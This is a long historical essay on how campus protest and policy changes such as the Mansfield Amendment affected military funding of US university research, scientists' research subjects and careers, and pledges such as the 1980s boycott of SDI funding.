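The strongest case that protest reduced military funding of universities is that of MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory and Michigan's Willow Run. Both left their universities in 1973, mainly because of protest in MIT's case and partly in Michigan's. Neither was a federal research centre, so the government probably counted their contracts as university research. If so, their departure removed about $30 million a year from DoD's funding of university research, a little over a tenth of the 1969 total, though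 both laboratories kept working for DoD.

Protest may also have made professors less willing to take DoD's money. Science for the People argued that criticism from students and colleagues lowered the status of military work, and pointed out that Jason had trouble recruiting for much of the 1970s. But DoD still rejected most of the proposals it received in 1971, so it had no general shortage of willing researchers.

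Comparing campuses could separate these causes better than national totals do. If protest directly reduced funding, universities with large protests should have lost more DoD money than quiet ones with similar departments. Comparing fields and types of institution would also help. The Mansfield Amendment should have hurt nuclear physics and pure mathematics most, while doubts like those raised by Hindsight should have reduced basic research in industry and DoD's own laboratories as well as at universities. To find out whether protest influenced the amendment, historians would need to read Mansfield's correspondence and what his colleagues said about the campuses when they agreed to it.

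## Did scientists' research subjects change?

Some scientists did change subject, but protest was seldom the direct cause. The professors in MIT's Fluid Mechanics Laboratory had started moving from missile problems to pollution and medicine about three years before the stoppage of March 1969. New civilian programmes drew other scientists towards energy, health and the environment, but these programmes seem to have taken over little former military work. In the 1970s ARPA, DoD's agency for long-range research, began asking AI researchers for practical results. Histories often blame this on the Mansfield Amendment, which probably played only a small part.

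### A laboratory that chose its own subjects

Ronald Probstein told the March 1969 meeting that the change at his laboratory had taken months of discussion. The professors understood how fluids flow and how fast chemicals react, and they looked for civilian problems that needed this knowledge. According to the talk that Allen published, James Fay and James Keck supervised the research on air and water pollution. Ascher Shapiro, known for his work on jet engines, took on medical research, and Probstein took on desalination.

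Power companies were considering chimneys as tall as the Empire State Building, and the group found that nobody really knew whether these would disperse the smoke properly. It also studied which chemicals a car engine leaves unburned, a question that researchers had largely ignored during fifty years of work on power and efficiency. In medicine, it worked out how a bladder infection can travel up to the kidney against the flow of urine.

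| | About 1966 | Early 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | About 6 | 9 or 10 |
| Graduate students | About 20 | About 30 |
| Research budget | $300,000 a year | $600,000 a year |
| Defence research with little social use | 100 per cent | 35 per cent, or about $210,000 |
| Socially oriented research | None | 65 per cent, or about $390,000 |

Besides the Navy, the sponsors of the new work included the National Institutes of Health, the Public Health Service, the government's Office of Saline Water and the Edison Electric Institute, a power industry body.

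The percentages make the change look more drastic than it was. Because the budget had doubled, the old kind of defence research fell by only about $90,000 a year. Most of the civilian research was added to the defence work rather than replacing it.

Shapiro was less new to medical research than Probstein suggested. The National Academy of Engineering's *Memorial Tributes* (2016) dates his "decisive turn" to the subject to the early 1960s, and his obituary in MIT News gives the same date. He later studied how fluid moves through tubes that can collapse, as blood vessels can, using equations similar in form to those for compressible gases. Probstein's change of subject lasted too. HandWiki's *Ronald F. Probstein* (2022) lists desalination and synthetic fuels among his main subjects, alongside missile re-entry.

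The laboratory's students also began to take different jobs. Probstein estimated that about 80 per cent of those who did not go into university teaching had previously gone into defence, mainly the missile industry. In the six months before his talk, more than half of the graduates had joined companies that were doing socially oriented research or moving into it. The laboratory had only about 30 graduate students, so this may have been a handful of people.

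### Why the Instrumentation Laboratory could not do the same

The Instrumentation Laboratory received $27 million a year from the Pentagon, roughly 70 times what Probstein's group spent on its civilian projects, so a few small grants could not have replaced that money. Probstein's group could also add new work before giving up the old, so its professors did not have to choose between changing subject and losing their jobs. Its research was unclassified, which made it easier to show to a hospital or a power company.

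Students also seemed easier to redirect than experienced specialists. D. S. Dayton, who was starting two small companies to develop civilian technology, told the same meeting that a specialist with ten or fifteen years in electronic countermeasures, which jam or deceive enemy radar, could not move to housing or transport without retraining completely. He was retraining too and found it very hard. He had more hope for students because he thought they could still go in any direction. An audience member doubted this, because students had trained at universities with many defence contracts and lived in a society that talked constantly about war.

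If Dayton was right, a professor with graduate students could change research subjects much faster than the Instrumentation Laboratory's career specialists, because the students are replaced every few years.

### How many others changed by choice?

Few engineers seem to have followed Probstein's group. According to Wisnioski's *Engineers for Change* (2012), the engineers who criticised their profession were a dissident minority. In remarks published by Olin College (2022), he said that engineers could compare their employers' claims of progress with what they had seen inside the companies. Some began to wonder whether they should have trained for military work.

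Conservative colleagues dismissed these critics as Luddites, but Wisnioski argues that the critics changed how the profession's leaders talked about technology. The leaders began to describe it as a force accelerating faster than institutions could handle, and brought in "sociotechnologists" to help society adjust. Engineers who accepted this view had little reason to change what they worked on, because they attributed the harm to the nature of technology instead of to what engineers chose to build.

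Some scientists had changed fields for moral reasons before the Vietnam era. Bridger mentions Norbert Wiener and Leo Szilard, who turned to subjects such as biology and medicine after the atomic bombings of Japan, but most physicists and chemists stayed in their fields.

Scientists could also change subject without leaving a weapons laboratory. At the March 1969 meeting, L. W. Gruenberg described a group at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs. The group had spent about two years developing ways to detect and measure nuclear materials inside unopened luggage or containers. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons would need such methods, so physicists could use their weapons knowledge to limit weapons. Gruenberg thought that staff who feared losing their jobs when a weapons project ended might welcome such a change.

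### The new civilian programmes

The federal government created or expanded several programmes that might have drawn scientists away from military work. The Nixon administration set up the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, and Congress greatly expanded cancer research in 1971. That year NSF also started Research Applied to National Needs, which paid for applied work on subjects such as solar energy, pollution and earthquake damage. Fighting pollution was already a fashionable cause. In Caltech's magazine (1970), the university's president, Harold Brown, compared joining the environmental bandwagon to "being against sin".

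No reliable total exists for how much former military work these programmes absorbed. At MIT it was probably very little. Time saw Jerome Wiesner's selection as president in 1971 as a sign of the institute's slow transition away from military research. But his predecessor, Howard Johnson, wrote in MIT's report for 1970–71 that support for new work on the environment and health was "difficult to obtain". Federal graduate fellowships had also fallen by about 40 per cent nationwide in four years, which made it harder to recruit the students whom Dayton expected to take up new subjects.

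Civilian agencies were often poorly prepared to take on scientists from defence. M. C. Grignetti, who worked on Defense Department projects, said in 1969 that the agriculture and health departments badly wanted physicists and chemists to study pollution but lacked the staff to manage the contracts. Established specialists could also be an obstacle. Probstein recalled that when his group looked for money in its new fields, the experts were always the most reluctant to listen.

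The government did convert part of one weapons centre, the Army's biological warfare centre at Fort Detrick, Maryland. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and two years later he announced that part of the site would become a cancer research centre. The government had cancelled the weapons programme there and was willing to pay for civilian research in its place, neither of which was true of MIT's missile laboratory.

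By 1979 DoD supplied 44 per cent of federal money for science and technology, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, and civilian agencies supplied the rest. DoD's share rose during President Reagan's military build-up, reaching 63 per cent by 1987, its highest level since 1962. These figures cover industry as well as universities, so they are only a rough guide to what academic scientists worked on.

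### Protests against computing and AI

Protests changed where some computing projects took place more than what researchers studied. According to *The People of ILLIAC IV*, a research site by michalbrennek, pressure on ARPA's funding had already reduced the Illinois supercomputer to a single block of 64 processors by 1969. The protests that sent it to California peaked the following year.

The ARPA Network, the forerunner of the internet, continued through the protests. Its first four sites included SRI, which could keep its part of the project when it left Stanford (Mason, 2020, *ARPANET and the Politics of Science at Three Californian Universities*).

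MIT's AI researchers were a more direct target. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that antiwar protesters forced the programmers in Marvin Minsky's laboratory to work behind locked doors and barricades. The laboratory depended on ARPA, which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of ARPA's AI money went to MIT and Stanford.

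Minsky sponsored the March 1969 faculty statement, but he did not think military funding had corrupted his own work. He reportedly thought money from the Commerce or Education departments would have done more intellectual harm.

This was a reasonable view of how ARPA treated him. ARPA supported groups it knew well and did not require formal competitive review or specific results. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had come from a military contractor and had earlier taught at MIT. Civilian money was not always free of political pressure either. An audience member at the March 1969 meeting recalled that NSF had held up a Berkeley mathematician's grant application after he criticised the war during a visit to Moscow.

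Historians disagree about whether such generous funding still shaped the field. Paul Edwards, whom Haigh quotes, argues that the military's interest in command and control fundamentally influenced Licklider's vision of interactive computing. Haigh sees AI's founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who spent a little Cold War money on their own obsessions. Philip Agre, who trained in AI at MIT, wrote that if the field served the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master".

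As with the Stanford contracts, these views are partly compatible, because ARPA let Minsky choose his problems but also decided to fund AI much more generously than other subjects. The barricades protected the laboratory from disruption, and Haigh gives no evidence that the protests changed what it studied.

### Did the Mansfield Amendment end open-ended AI funding?

ARPA became the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 1972, and its support for AI became more conditional over the decade. A speech-understanding programme that began in 1971 set its targets in advance, including a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an error rate below 10 per cent. A study group led by the AI researcher Allen Newell had drawn up the targets, so researchers helped to introduce this style of funding. A system at Carnegie Mellon University met the targets in 1976. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's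 director in 1975, went further and pressed AI researchers to justify their projects by military usefulness and measurable goals.

*The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2009), a history by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, links the new emphasis on applications to the amendment. Nilsson's example is the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California, which was founded in 1972 specifically to pursue applications and received much of its early support from DARPA. Haigh similarly attributes the change to a law inspired by fears of military power over universities, but he dates it to 1973, when Congress had already loosened the original rule.

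Some evidence supports the usual account. Alan Blue, an administrator in ARPA's computing office, later said that its objectives had changed along with "the political and budget climate". Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* traces this to pressure from Congress, including the amendment, and to changes inside DoD. Even under the looser rule, officials had to be able to give a military reason for their projects. They may have become more cautious about open-ended research long before anyone rejected a project.

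But ARPA had approved all its projects under the strict rule, and its turn towards military needs had begun before the amendment. Its total budget had also fallen, from nearly $300 million in the mid-1960s to just over $200 million in the early 1970s, so it had reason to be more selective. Good Science Project, which studies how science funding works, emphasises the growth of bureaucracy and procurement rules after Vietnam and Watergate. These would have made informal, long-term grants harder to award in any subject.

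AI also lost funding in cases the amendment could not explain. American support for machine translation largely ended after a critical scientific review in 1966, three years before the amendment. Britain had no such law, but in 1973 its Science Research Council used a report by the mathematician James Lighthill to justify withdrawing money from the country's leading AI laboratory, at Edinburgh. Researchers in both countries had promised far more than they could deliver. Because AI was expensive and had little commercial use, the early laboratories depended on a few sponsors, and disappointing one could do great damage.

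DARPA later returned to AI on a large scale without the rule being repealed. *Strategic computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) traces its renewed pursuit of machine intelligence from 1983 to 1993. The amendment probably strengthened the position of officials who already wanted applications, but budgets, the agency's leadership and the slow progress of AI seem to have mattered more.

The change may not have affected most AI researchers. Haigh found that the field's main membership group grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, much faster than its parent body, the Association for Computing Machinery. Membership is a poor measure of funding, since people could join without a grant, but the figures show that interest in AI was growing while DARPA was becoming more demanding. The large informal contracts had only ever gone to a few institutions, whose researchers wrote many of the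 memoirs and gave many of the speeches. Their experience has therefore probably had too much influence on accounts of the decade.

### New sponsors for the same research

Scientists could also change how they described their work without changing the work. Grignetti said in March 1969 that researchers often did "incredible stretching" to persuade a military agency that a civilian idea, such as using computers for teaching or finding information, had a military use. That was before the amendment, so researchers were already giving military reasons for civilian work when Congress began to demand them. Others gave civilian reasons for work with military uses, as most of MIT's review panel did in defending the research on vertical-takeoff aircraft.

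This counts as relabelling if the researchers would have done the same work anyway. A mathematician who describes the same theorem differently to the Army and to NSF has only relabelled it. The Navy's support for Probstein's socially oriented research was different, because the professors had changed the problems they worked on, even though the military was still paying.

Probstein made a similar distinction when someone asked how basic research could survive without DoD funding. He wanted scientists to look for new uses for their knowledge. Carrying on with the same research and merely getting the money "from clean hands", he said, would not be much of a change. The questioner thought this did not solve the problem, since pure science had no direct practical aim to redirect.

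DoD's share of university research money fell partly because existing research moved to other sponsors, so the fall overstates how far scientists changed their subjects. For example, NSF planned to take over 12 laboratories from ARPA, and the people in them could continue with much the same work.

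## What happened to the scientists' careers?

Many young scientists left universities in the 1970s, and those who had relied on DoD money were more likely to leave than their peers. Gross and colleagues trace this to the steep fall in DoD funding, and also find that fewer people with doctorates went into the defence industry. Protest was only one cause of that fall. A shortage of jobs in physics, the science that depended most on federal money, had begun before most of the large protests. A few protesters lost their jobs, though the best-known ones did well.

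### Scientists who relied on DoD

It is hard to tell from national totals what DoD's cuts did, because so much else was changing at universities. The historian David Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, shows that enrolments in nearly every subject faltered in the early 1970s, as the economy stagnated, relations with the Soviet Union improved and the government cut spending on education and defence.

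A July 2026 study by Gross and colleagues compares the careers of scientists who had DoD funding in 1970 with those of their peers, to separate the effect of the cuts from that of the bad economy. It also examines whether the areas of technology most exposed to the cuts changed more than others. Both groups of scientists lived through the same economy, so if those who had relied on DoD fared worse, the loss of its money is a likely reason.

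The clearest effect was on early-career scientists, many of whom went to industry. This makes sense, because junior researchers may depend on grants for their salaries, while tenured professors are still paid if they lose one. Some scientists began to patent more, but the numbers of university scientists and new doctorates declined, as did the amount of published research. Inventions that drew on science also seem to have become rarer in the technologies DoD had supported, and the United States lost some of its lead in those fields.

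The cuts eventually affected the military too. Fewer people with doctorates joined defence companies and laboratories. In the areas of technology most exposed to the cuts, defence patents that drew on science increased at first and then declined for a long time. This is probably because companies first gained the scientists universities were losing, then ran short because universities were training fewer new ones.

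This result supports John Foster's case that DoD should itself pay for university science. It also fits the view of two antiwar researchers, Glantz and Albers, who argued in *Department of Defense R & D in the University* (1974) that DoD designed its research programmes intelligently. If DoD was buying research it could use, it would eventually miss that research when it stopped paying.

Protesters who wanted to weaken the military could therefore claim some success. But it came too slowly to affect the war in Vietnam, and it came from shrinking university science as a whole, including work unrelated to weapons.

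### How much of this was due to protest?

The comparison measures how losing DoD funding affected scientists. Their careers would have suffered in the same way whether protesters, senators or budget officials were responsible for the loss.

Protest may also have affected careers without changing anyone's funding. A young engineer with a Navy contract might have left a university because students picketed the laboratory, or because colleagues disapproved of the work. The comparison would attribute this departure to the cuts. Comparing campuses, as with funding, would help separate the effects of protest from those of the cuts.

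Comparing these scientists with their peers is also difficult. DoD paid for a great deal of electronics and engineering, and people in those fields could probably find work in industry more easily than most scientists could, so some would have left even without the cuts. The peers must therefore be in similar fields and at a similar career stage. They must also have been unaffected by the cuts, which is unlikely, since scientists who lost DoD grants applied to the same civilian agencies as everyone else. If that competition hurt the peers, the gap between the two groups understates the total damage.

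### The shortage of physics jobs

Physics had the sharpest boom and bust of any subject. American universities awarded about 500 doctorates in physics in 1955, 1,000 in 1965 and more than 1,500 in 1970, according to Physics Today (2018). Weapons laboratories and aircraft companies competed for the graduates. One advertisement showed a Douglas Aircraft engineer's house in California, with a question about whether readers could expect to live in one like it. Jobs accounted for 44 per cent of Physics Today's advertisements outside the classified pages in January 1958, but only one of 116 in January 1975.

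The American Institute of Physics (AIP), which publishes the magazine, ran a service that matched physicists with job vacancies. Its figures for 1962, 1968 and 1971 are below, along with a figure from Optica, the professional society for optics, for a physics meeting in April 1970.

| Year | Jobs listed | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 514 | 449 |
| 1968 | 253 | 989 |
| 1970 (April meeting) | 63 | 1,010 |
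| 1971 | 53 | 1,053 |

These figures overstate the job shortage, because an employer with plenty of applicants had little reason to list a vacancy. Lee Grodzins, an MIT physicist who headed an American Physical Society committee on the problem, made a fuller estimate. Physics Today's *Loans for out-of-work scientists proposed* (1971) reports that about 1,500 new PhDs and 1,700 experienced ones were looking for work in 1970. About 1,100 of the new PhDs found acceptable positions, but only about 900 of the experienced ones did. The number of employed physicists grew by no more than 100 that year, compared with about 1,200 in 1967.

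This need not contradict Gross and colleagues, who find that early-career scientists were the ones who left. Many of Grodzins's "experienced" physicists were not senior. According to Europhysics News (1971), many of those looking for new posts in 1970 were assistant and associate professors without tenure, or staff of national laboratories such as Brookhaven and Oak Ridge. AIP surveyed experienced PhDs who had used its placement service that year, and close to 40 per cent of the 202 who replied had left physics.

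Few physicists were out of work. Grodzins put unemployment at about 4 per cent for new PhDs and 1.5 to 2.5 per cent for all physicists. The economist Allan Cartter had predicted that people with doctorates would seldom be unemployed, because they would "bump" less qualified candidates out of other jobs. Time's *Graduates and Jobs* gives an example from Dayton, Texas, a town of 3,000, where the high school hired Clement Lam, who had a PhD from Ohio University, to teach its only physics course and some mathematics. Fourteen other PhDs had applied. Chemists also faced a shortage of jobs, with 819 PhDs listed for 23 vacancies.

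In *On physics and employment of physicists in 1970*, AIP's director, H. William Koch, blamed the shortage of physics jobs on an unusual coincidence. Jobs became scarce at the same time in university teaching, federally funded research and industry, the three main sources of work for physicists. University enrolment grew more slowly from around 1969, when the first large group of children born after the war graduated. Companies were hiring fewer people because the economy was weak.

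Koch thought federal money mattered most. More than half of physicists worked mainly in research and development. Physics research took longer to pay off than research in most other fields and needed expensive equipment, so companies left much of it to the government. A small budget cut could also greatly reduce hiring. If a laboratory had already committed $90,000 of a $100,000 budget to its existing staff and machines, a 5 per cent cut would remove half the money left for new people.

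The shortage varied by field within physics. Nuclear and particle physicists had difficulty finding jobs in 1970, while people in acoustics and optics apparently did not. The Mansfield Amendment may explain part of this difference, since the Air Force dropped nearly all its nuclear physics projects under it. But the amendment cannot have started the shortage. Arnold Strassenburg, who worked on education and manpower at AIP, wrote in April 1970 that evidence of a shortage had been gathering since 1967, two years before Congress passed the amendment.

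Koch did not list protest among his three causes, although he was writing at the height of the argument over military research. Physics Today's *The last crisis of US physics* (2026) gives more weight to the antiwar movement, which it describes as challenging physicists' moral standing while the Nixon administration was cutting their funds. But it attributes the crash itself to the cuts. The crash lasted 15 years, and the article calls it worse than the one physics suffered in the Great Depression.

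### Who was responsible for the unemployed?

In June 1969 R. Hobart Ellis, the editor of Physics Today, wrote that he would like to leave the responsibility for finding a job "to the physicist himself". Graduate students were furious. William Greenberg of San Diego State College thought it dishonest to encourage students to study physics and then disown them when they could not find work.

Radical scientists were already arguing that unemployment among scientists was a political problem. Science for the People's *Unemployment of Scientists and Engineers* criticised explanations that blamed individuals for choosing the wrong field or failing to market themselves, and pointed out that scientists under 50 had trained while military spending was high. This was a fair point about physics, where the government had encouraged much of the growth. But it did not help the protesters persuade the scientists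 affected, since cutting military research without replacing it would put more of them out of work.

Some politicians tried to address unemployment among scientists by helping them move into civilian work. In March 1971 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed loans of up to $12,000 for unemployed scientists and engineers who were moving out of defence and space research. Borrowers would start repaying three months after they found a job that paid at least two-thirds of their old salary. Kennedy noted that 3 per cent of scientists and engineers were unemployed, the highest rate since the government began recording it in 1958.

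Two weeks later the White House announced its own $42 million programme. It allotted $25 million to retraining people for fields such as the environment, health and urban problems, and $10 million to helping 10,000 families move, about $1,000 each. The money came from funds already in that year's budget. Retraining could not do much unless someone was hiring in the new fields, and civilian agencies were struggling to find money for those fields.

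Students responded to the shortage faster than the government did. Koch reported that new graduate enrolment in physics had already fallen by about 20 per cent, and he worried that an overreaction would harm the field for a decade or more. Kaiser compares the growth and collapse of physics doctorates to a speculative bubble, in which hope and hype push numbers up until they fall as sharply as they rose.

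Those who stayed had to wait longer for a permanent job. Of the new physics PhDs who answered an AIP survey in September 1970, 26 per cent had taken a temporary postdoctoral post and 24 per cent had no job offer. AIP followed up the next February, mainly with people from these two groups. Of 537 people, 35 were unemployed, 181 were in temporary posts and 321 had regular jobs, but only 214 of those 321 were using their physics extensively. Temporary posts later became a normal stage of a scientific career. By 2004, 67 per cent of new physics PhDs said they would take one.

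### From university computing to Xerox

The most famous move to industry was in computing. Xerox, the photocopier company, opened a research centre in Palo Alto, near Stanford, in 1970. Robert Taylor did much of the recruiting for its computer laboratory. He had run ARPA's computing office until 1969 and knew most of the leading researchers because he had funded their work. His recruits included Butler Lampson and Charles Thacker, who had worked on an ARPA project at Berkeley that let many people use one computer at once. Others came from SRI. The centre later built the Alto, an early personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen, and Ethernet, a way of connecting computers in a building.

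Lampson, Thacker and several colleagues needed new jobs whatever happened to ARPA, because they had joined a start-up, the Berkeley Computer Corporation, that was running out of money. The move to Xerox is often attributed to the Mansfield Amendment, but the amendment had not made ARPA reject a single project. The more general uncertainty about ARPA's funding may have made Xerox's offer more attractive.

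Still, the move shows how cuts in military research could change what scientists did. Their new employer wanted office machines, and they had the time and money to invent them. DoD had trained these scientists and lost them to a civilian company. The 25 staff who took their contracts from Stanford to SRI in 1969 also left a university, but they kept working for the military. Both groups would count as departures from academic science, so we can't work out how many people gave up military work just from the number who left universities.

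### When companies replace federal money

Scientists could also stay at a university and look for money from companies. Babina, He and colleagues examined this in *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), which uses recent data and so offers a useful check on the history. They followed about 18,000 people who had worked on research grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. They identified narrow fields, such as research on cardiovascular disease, where federal funding suddenly fell by at least 40 per cent. They compared researchers in those fields with others whose fields had never had such a cut, allowing for differences between universities and departments.

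Private money made up part of the loss. In fields that received any private funding, it rose by 29 per cent, and researchers' total funding fell by only 14 per cent. But their output changed:

- They published about 15 per cent fewer papers, and the missing papers tended to be the more basic and more cited ones.
- Their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, though the extra patents were of lower quality.
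- Their chance of founding a high-tech company fell by about 80 per cent of the average rate, mostly among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

Babina and colleagues think the terms of the funding explain most of this. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish or start a company, while companies write contracts that give them rights to the results. In over 40 per cent of cases where a company owned a patent from this research, that same company had funded the work. By chance, the owner and funder would have matched in 1.6 per cent of cases.

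The pattern resembles what Gross and colleagues find for the 1970s, when some scientists patented more while overall research output declined. Many protesters hoped that civilian public money would replace DoD's, but where companies supplied the money instead, research could become less open than under an unclassified military contract, which let professors publish.

The recent cuts, however, were temporary and affected one narrow field at a time, while DoD's cuts were deep and covered many fields at once. Industry was also hiring less in 1970, so universities probably found it harder to replace federal money then. The recent study measured publications with a database that mainly covers medicine and biology, which were not DoD's main subjects.

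A newer survey suggests that young scientists still react most strongly. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, questioned 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine shortly after the federal government made major changes to science funding in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academic research, 22 percentage points below the share who recalled feeling that way six months earlier. These were intentions, and respondents may have misremembered their earlier feelings. Azoulay and colleagues warned, in an article that AAU summarised, that companies expected to hire these same people in two to five years. A similar delay would help to explain why defence companies did well at first in the 1970s and suffered later.

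### What happened to the protesters

H. Bruce Franklin, who received the most severe punishment, was a tenured professor of English at Stanford and a leading campus radical, not a scientist. In early 1971 he heckled Henry Cabot Lodge, a former ambassador to South Vietnam, and, during protests against the invasion of Laos, allegedly urged a crowd to wage a "people's war" against the university's computer centre. Stanford fired him. The chemist Linus Pauling called it "a political firing", and Leslie agrees. Stanford argued that Franklin had incited disruption, which tenure does not protect, but the university had put up with years of disorder and clearly chose to make an example of him. He later became a professor at Rutgers University.

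Kenneth Pitzer, Stanford's president, also lost his post, though he opposed the war. Radicals picketed his house at all hours and poured paint over his head at a formal dinner. Leslie thinks conservatives did him more harm, by threatening to withhold financial support the university needed. Pitzer resigned in June 1970, after about a year and a half, and went back to being a chemistry professor.

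Scientists who already had secure posts could usually protest without damaging their careers. Activism does not seem to have harmed the research of Henry Kendall or Martin Perl, for example. Kendall, a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, shared the 1990 Nobel Prize in Physics for experiments he had been doing around the time of the stoppage. Perl, who helped found Science for the People, shared the 1995 prize for discovering a new particle at Stanford's accelerator centre in the mid-1970s.

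Some of the students did well too. Alan Chodos, whose thesis had stalled while he was organising the stoppage, became a physicist and later a senior official of the American Physical Society. Stanton Glantz, who had studied Stanford's contracts, became one of the country's best-known researchers on the harms of tobacco. Jonathan Kabat left laboratory biology, took the name Jon Kabat-Zinn and made mindfulness meditation popular in medicine. His change of field was at least as great as any that SACC had asked of the missile engineers, but it is not clear that the protests caused it.

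These cases are a very small and unrepresentative sample. We know about them mainly because the people became famous or, in Franklin's case, because his punishment did. Hundreds of students helped with the March stoppage at MIT or joined the protests at Stanford, and anyone who lost a fellowship or quietly left science would be much harder to trace.

Some people without tenure thought they were at risk, like the Lincoln Laboratory employees who were afraid to circulate a leaflet. The job shortage would have made retaliation hard to prove. With about 20 applicants for each listed job, an employer could turn down a known activist without giving a reason, and the activist could not tell whether politics had played a part.

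## Have pledges to refuse weapons work held?

Some scientists pledged to refuse military work themselves instead of asking a university to ban it. There is little sign that many broke their pledges, but the pledges seldom stopped the work, because the Pentagon found other people to do it. The largest pledge, against President Reagan's missile defence programme in the 1980s, hurt the programme's reputation more than its staffing.

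### The Jasons

In 1966 the Jasons, the Pentagon's summer advisers, proposed a barrier of sensors and mines, backed by air strikes, to keep North Vietnamese troops and supplies out of the South. Many hoped it would replace the bombing of North Vietnam. By the autumn of 1967 they doubted that it would, and most of the committee advising on the barrier discussed resigning together, according to letters that Bridger found. Several members had promised to follow the Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky if he left. But he and Henry Kendall, who would soon help found the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued against a joint resignation. Kistiakowsky left quietly in January 1968, calling it a matter of individual conscience, and most of the others decided to wait.

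After that, people left one at a time. By January 1968 three Jasons had resigned and two had become inactive. Ten people who had attended the 1967 summer session skipped the next one, and the steering committee raised the pay in response. Edwin Salpeter resigned in May 1970, after American troops entered Cambodia. He wrote that he still believed in working from within but could no longer "do business as usual". The journalist Ann Finkbeiner, whom Bridger cites, estimates that as many as nine Jasons resigned after the barrier project.

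Most of the public campaign against the group came later. In 1971 the Pentagon Papers, a leaked official history of the war, revealed the Jasons' part in the barrier. Science for the People picketed Columbia's physics building every week, and in April 1972 professors and students occupied it for four days. In Trieste, 300 protesters confronted Jason physicists at a conference until riot police stepped in. Malvin Ruderman, a Columbia physicist, told the journal *Science* that it was "impossible to resign under this kind of tactic". The war had led members to resign, but the campaign probably made the remaining members less willing to do so.

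These professors lost little money by resigning, since they kept their university salaries, and the Pentagon replaced them easily. Engineers from military laboratories, defence companies and MITRE, a research corporation that had grown out of MIT, took over work on the barrier. One of them remembered it as the kind of project an engineer dreams about. The military never fully installed the barrier, but it used the sensors in ground fighting in South Vietnam.

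In 1973 an anonymous member of Jason said that the group should have refused the defence secretary in 1966 "and made a public statement". The members who resigned did so quietly, so they gave Congress and the public no reason to doubt the project. In 1973 Jason moved its contract to SRI, the institute Stanford had given up, and it was still writing classified reports for the Pentagon decades later.

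### The Star Wars pledge

President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in March 1983, and it soon had a nickname, Star Wars, and a five-year budget of $26 billion. James Ionson, who directed the SDI office that recruited universities, told researchers that their participation would lend the programme prestige and "influence the Congress to be more generous", according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. MIT's president, Paul Gray, answered that nobody should treat SDI research at MIT as an endorsement of the programme.

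Ionson had in effect told academics that their names were as valuable as their work. In the summer of 1985 two physicists at Cornell, Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright, and two at the University of Illinois, John Kogut and Michael Weissman, began circulating a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". In the text, which APS has published, the signers said openly that they hoped to persuade the public and Congress to reject the programme. The organisers held press conferences and briefed members of Congress. Wright, who had studied under Kurt Gottfried, said in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Seeds of Science Advocacy* (2019) that Gottfried and Kendall had made this easier by getting people used to scientists taking strong political positions.

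Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge by May 1986. The American total later passed 7,000, and about 5,000 more people signed abroad. Science for the People's *Science and the Military*, a 1988 issue of the group's magazine, says the signers included 57 per cent of the faculty at the 20 highest-rated physics departments. At Princeton, 75 per cent of the physics faculty and 60 per cent of the mathematicians signed, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*.

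Most signers gave up money they did not yet have. The pledge covered only one programme, so people with other military grants could sign and keep them. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, argues that the scientists challenged military research while shaping identities that fitted existing institutions. Charles Schwartz, a Berkeley physicist who helped found Science for the People, thought signing a petition was "relatively easy". He stopped teaching physics to physics and engineering students to avoid training weapons makers.

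Scientists in government and industrial laboratories had more to lose by signing a pledge. Pierre Hohenberg of Bell Laboratories said that for them a pledge not to work on SDI was "the same as saying you want to quit your job". They instead wrote to Congress, asking it to limit SDI to exploratory research. More than 1,600 had signed the letter by June 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *`Star wars' under the gun*, and many of them were working on the programme.

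A few people did pay a high price:

- David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day.
- Richard Ruquist left a well-paid job at a defence contractor after 27 years in military research.
- Roy Woodruff gave up a senior post at the Livermore weapons laboratory because he thought colleagues were exaggerating its results on X-ray lasers. He said that the laboratory then demoted him to an entry-level position.

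Ronald Probstein, the MIT missile expert who had taken up desalination, also turned down SDI money, though he was reluctant because other funding was scarce.

Some officials tried to deter refusal. The director of an Army laboratory at Illinois ordered his staff to stop working with scientists who had publicly opposed SDI. Donald Hicks, who ran the Pentagon's research, said that professors were free to keep their mouths shut and that he was "also free not to give the money". The Illinois director withdrew his order after heavy criticism, and the Pentagon said that Hicks had been speaking hypothetically. But Science for the People pointed out that a successful threat would probably never become public.

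### Staffing the programme anyway

An SDI spokesman claimed in October 1987 that the boycott had had "absolutely no impact" on the programme. He was largely right about staffing. In constant 1982 dollars, university SDI funding rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133 million in 1986, while the pledge was spreading fastest, and was still $101 million in 1987. In Britain, 23 universities and polytechnics had received about 41 SDI contracts by 1992, according to Hansard (1992). Universities did only a few per cent of the research, and most of the money went to weapons laboratories and defence companies, whose employees had not taken the pledge.

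The boycott may have kept some of the best people out of the programme. Ionson had set out to recruit the country's most brilliant scientists, but he later said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". His superior, General James Abrahamson, admitted in 1986 that the campaign was "having a lot of impact", and that he would have liked many of the signers on his side.

The pledge probably had more effect in Congress, though other causes are hard to rule out. The figures below, from Physics Today's *SDI*, combine the programme's defence and energy budgets.

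| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $2.0 billion | $1.6 billion | 19 per cent |
| 1986 | $4.0 billion | $3.1 billion | 22 per cent |
| 1987 | $5.4 billion | $3.5 billion | 35 per cent |

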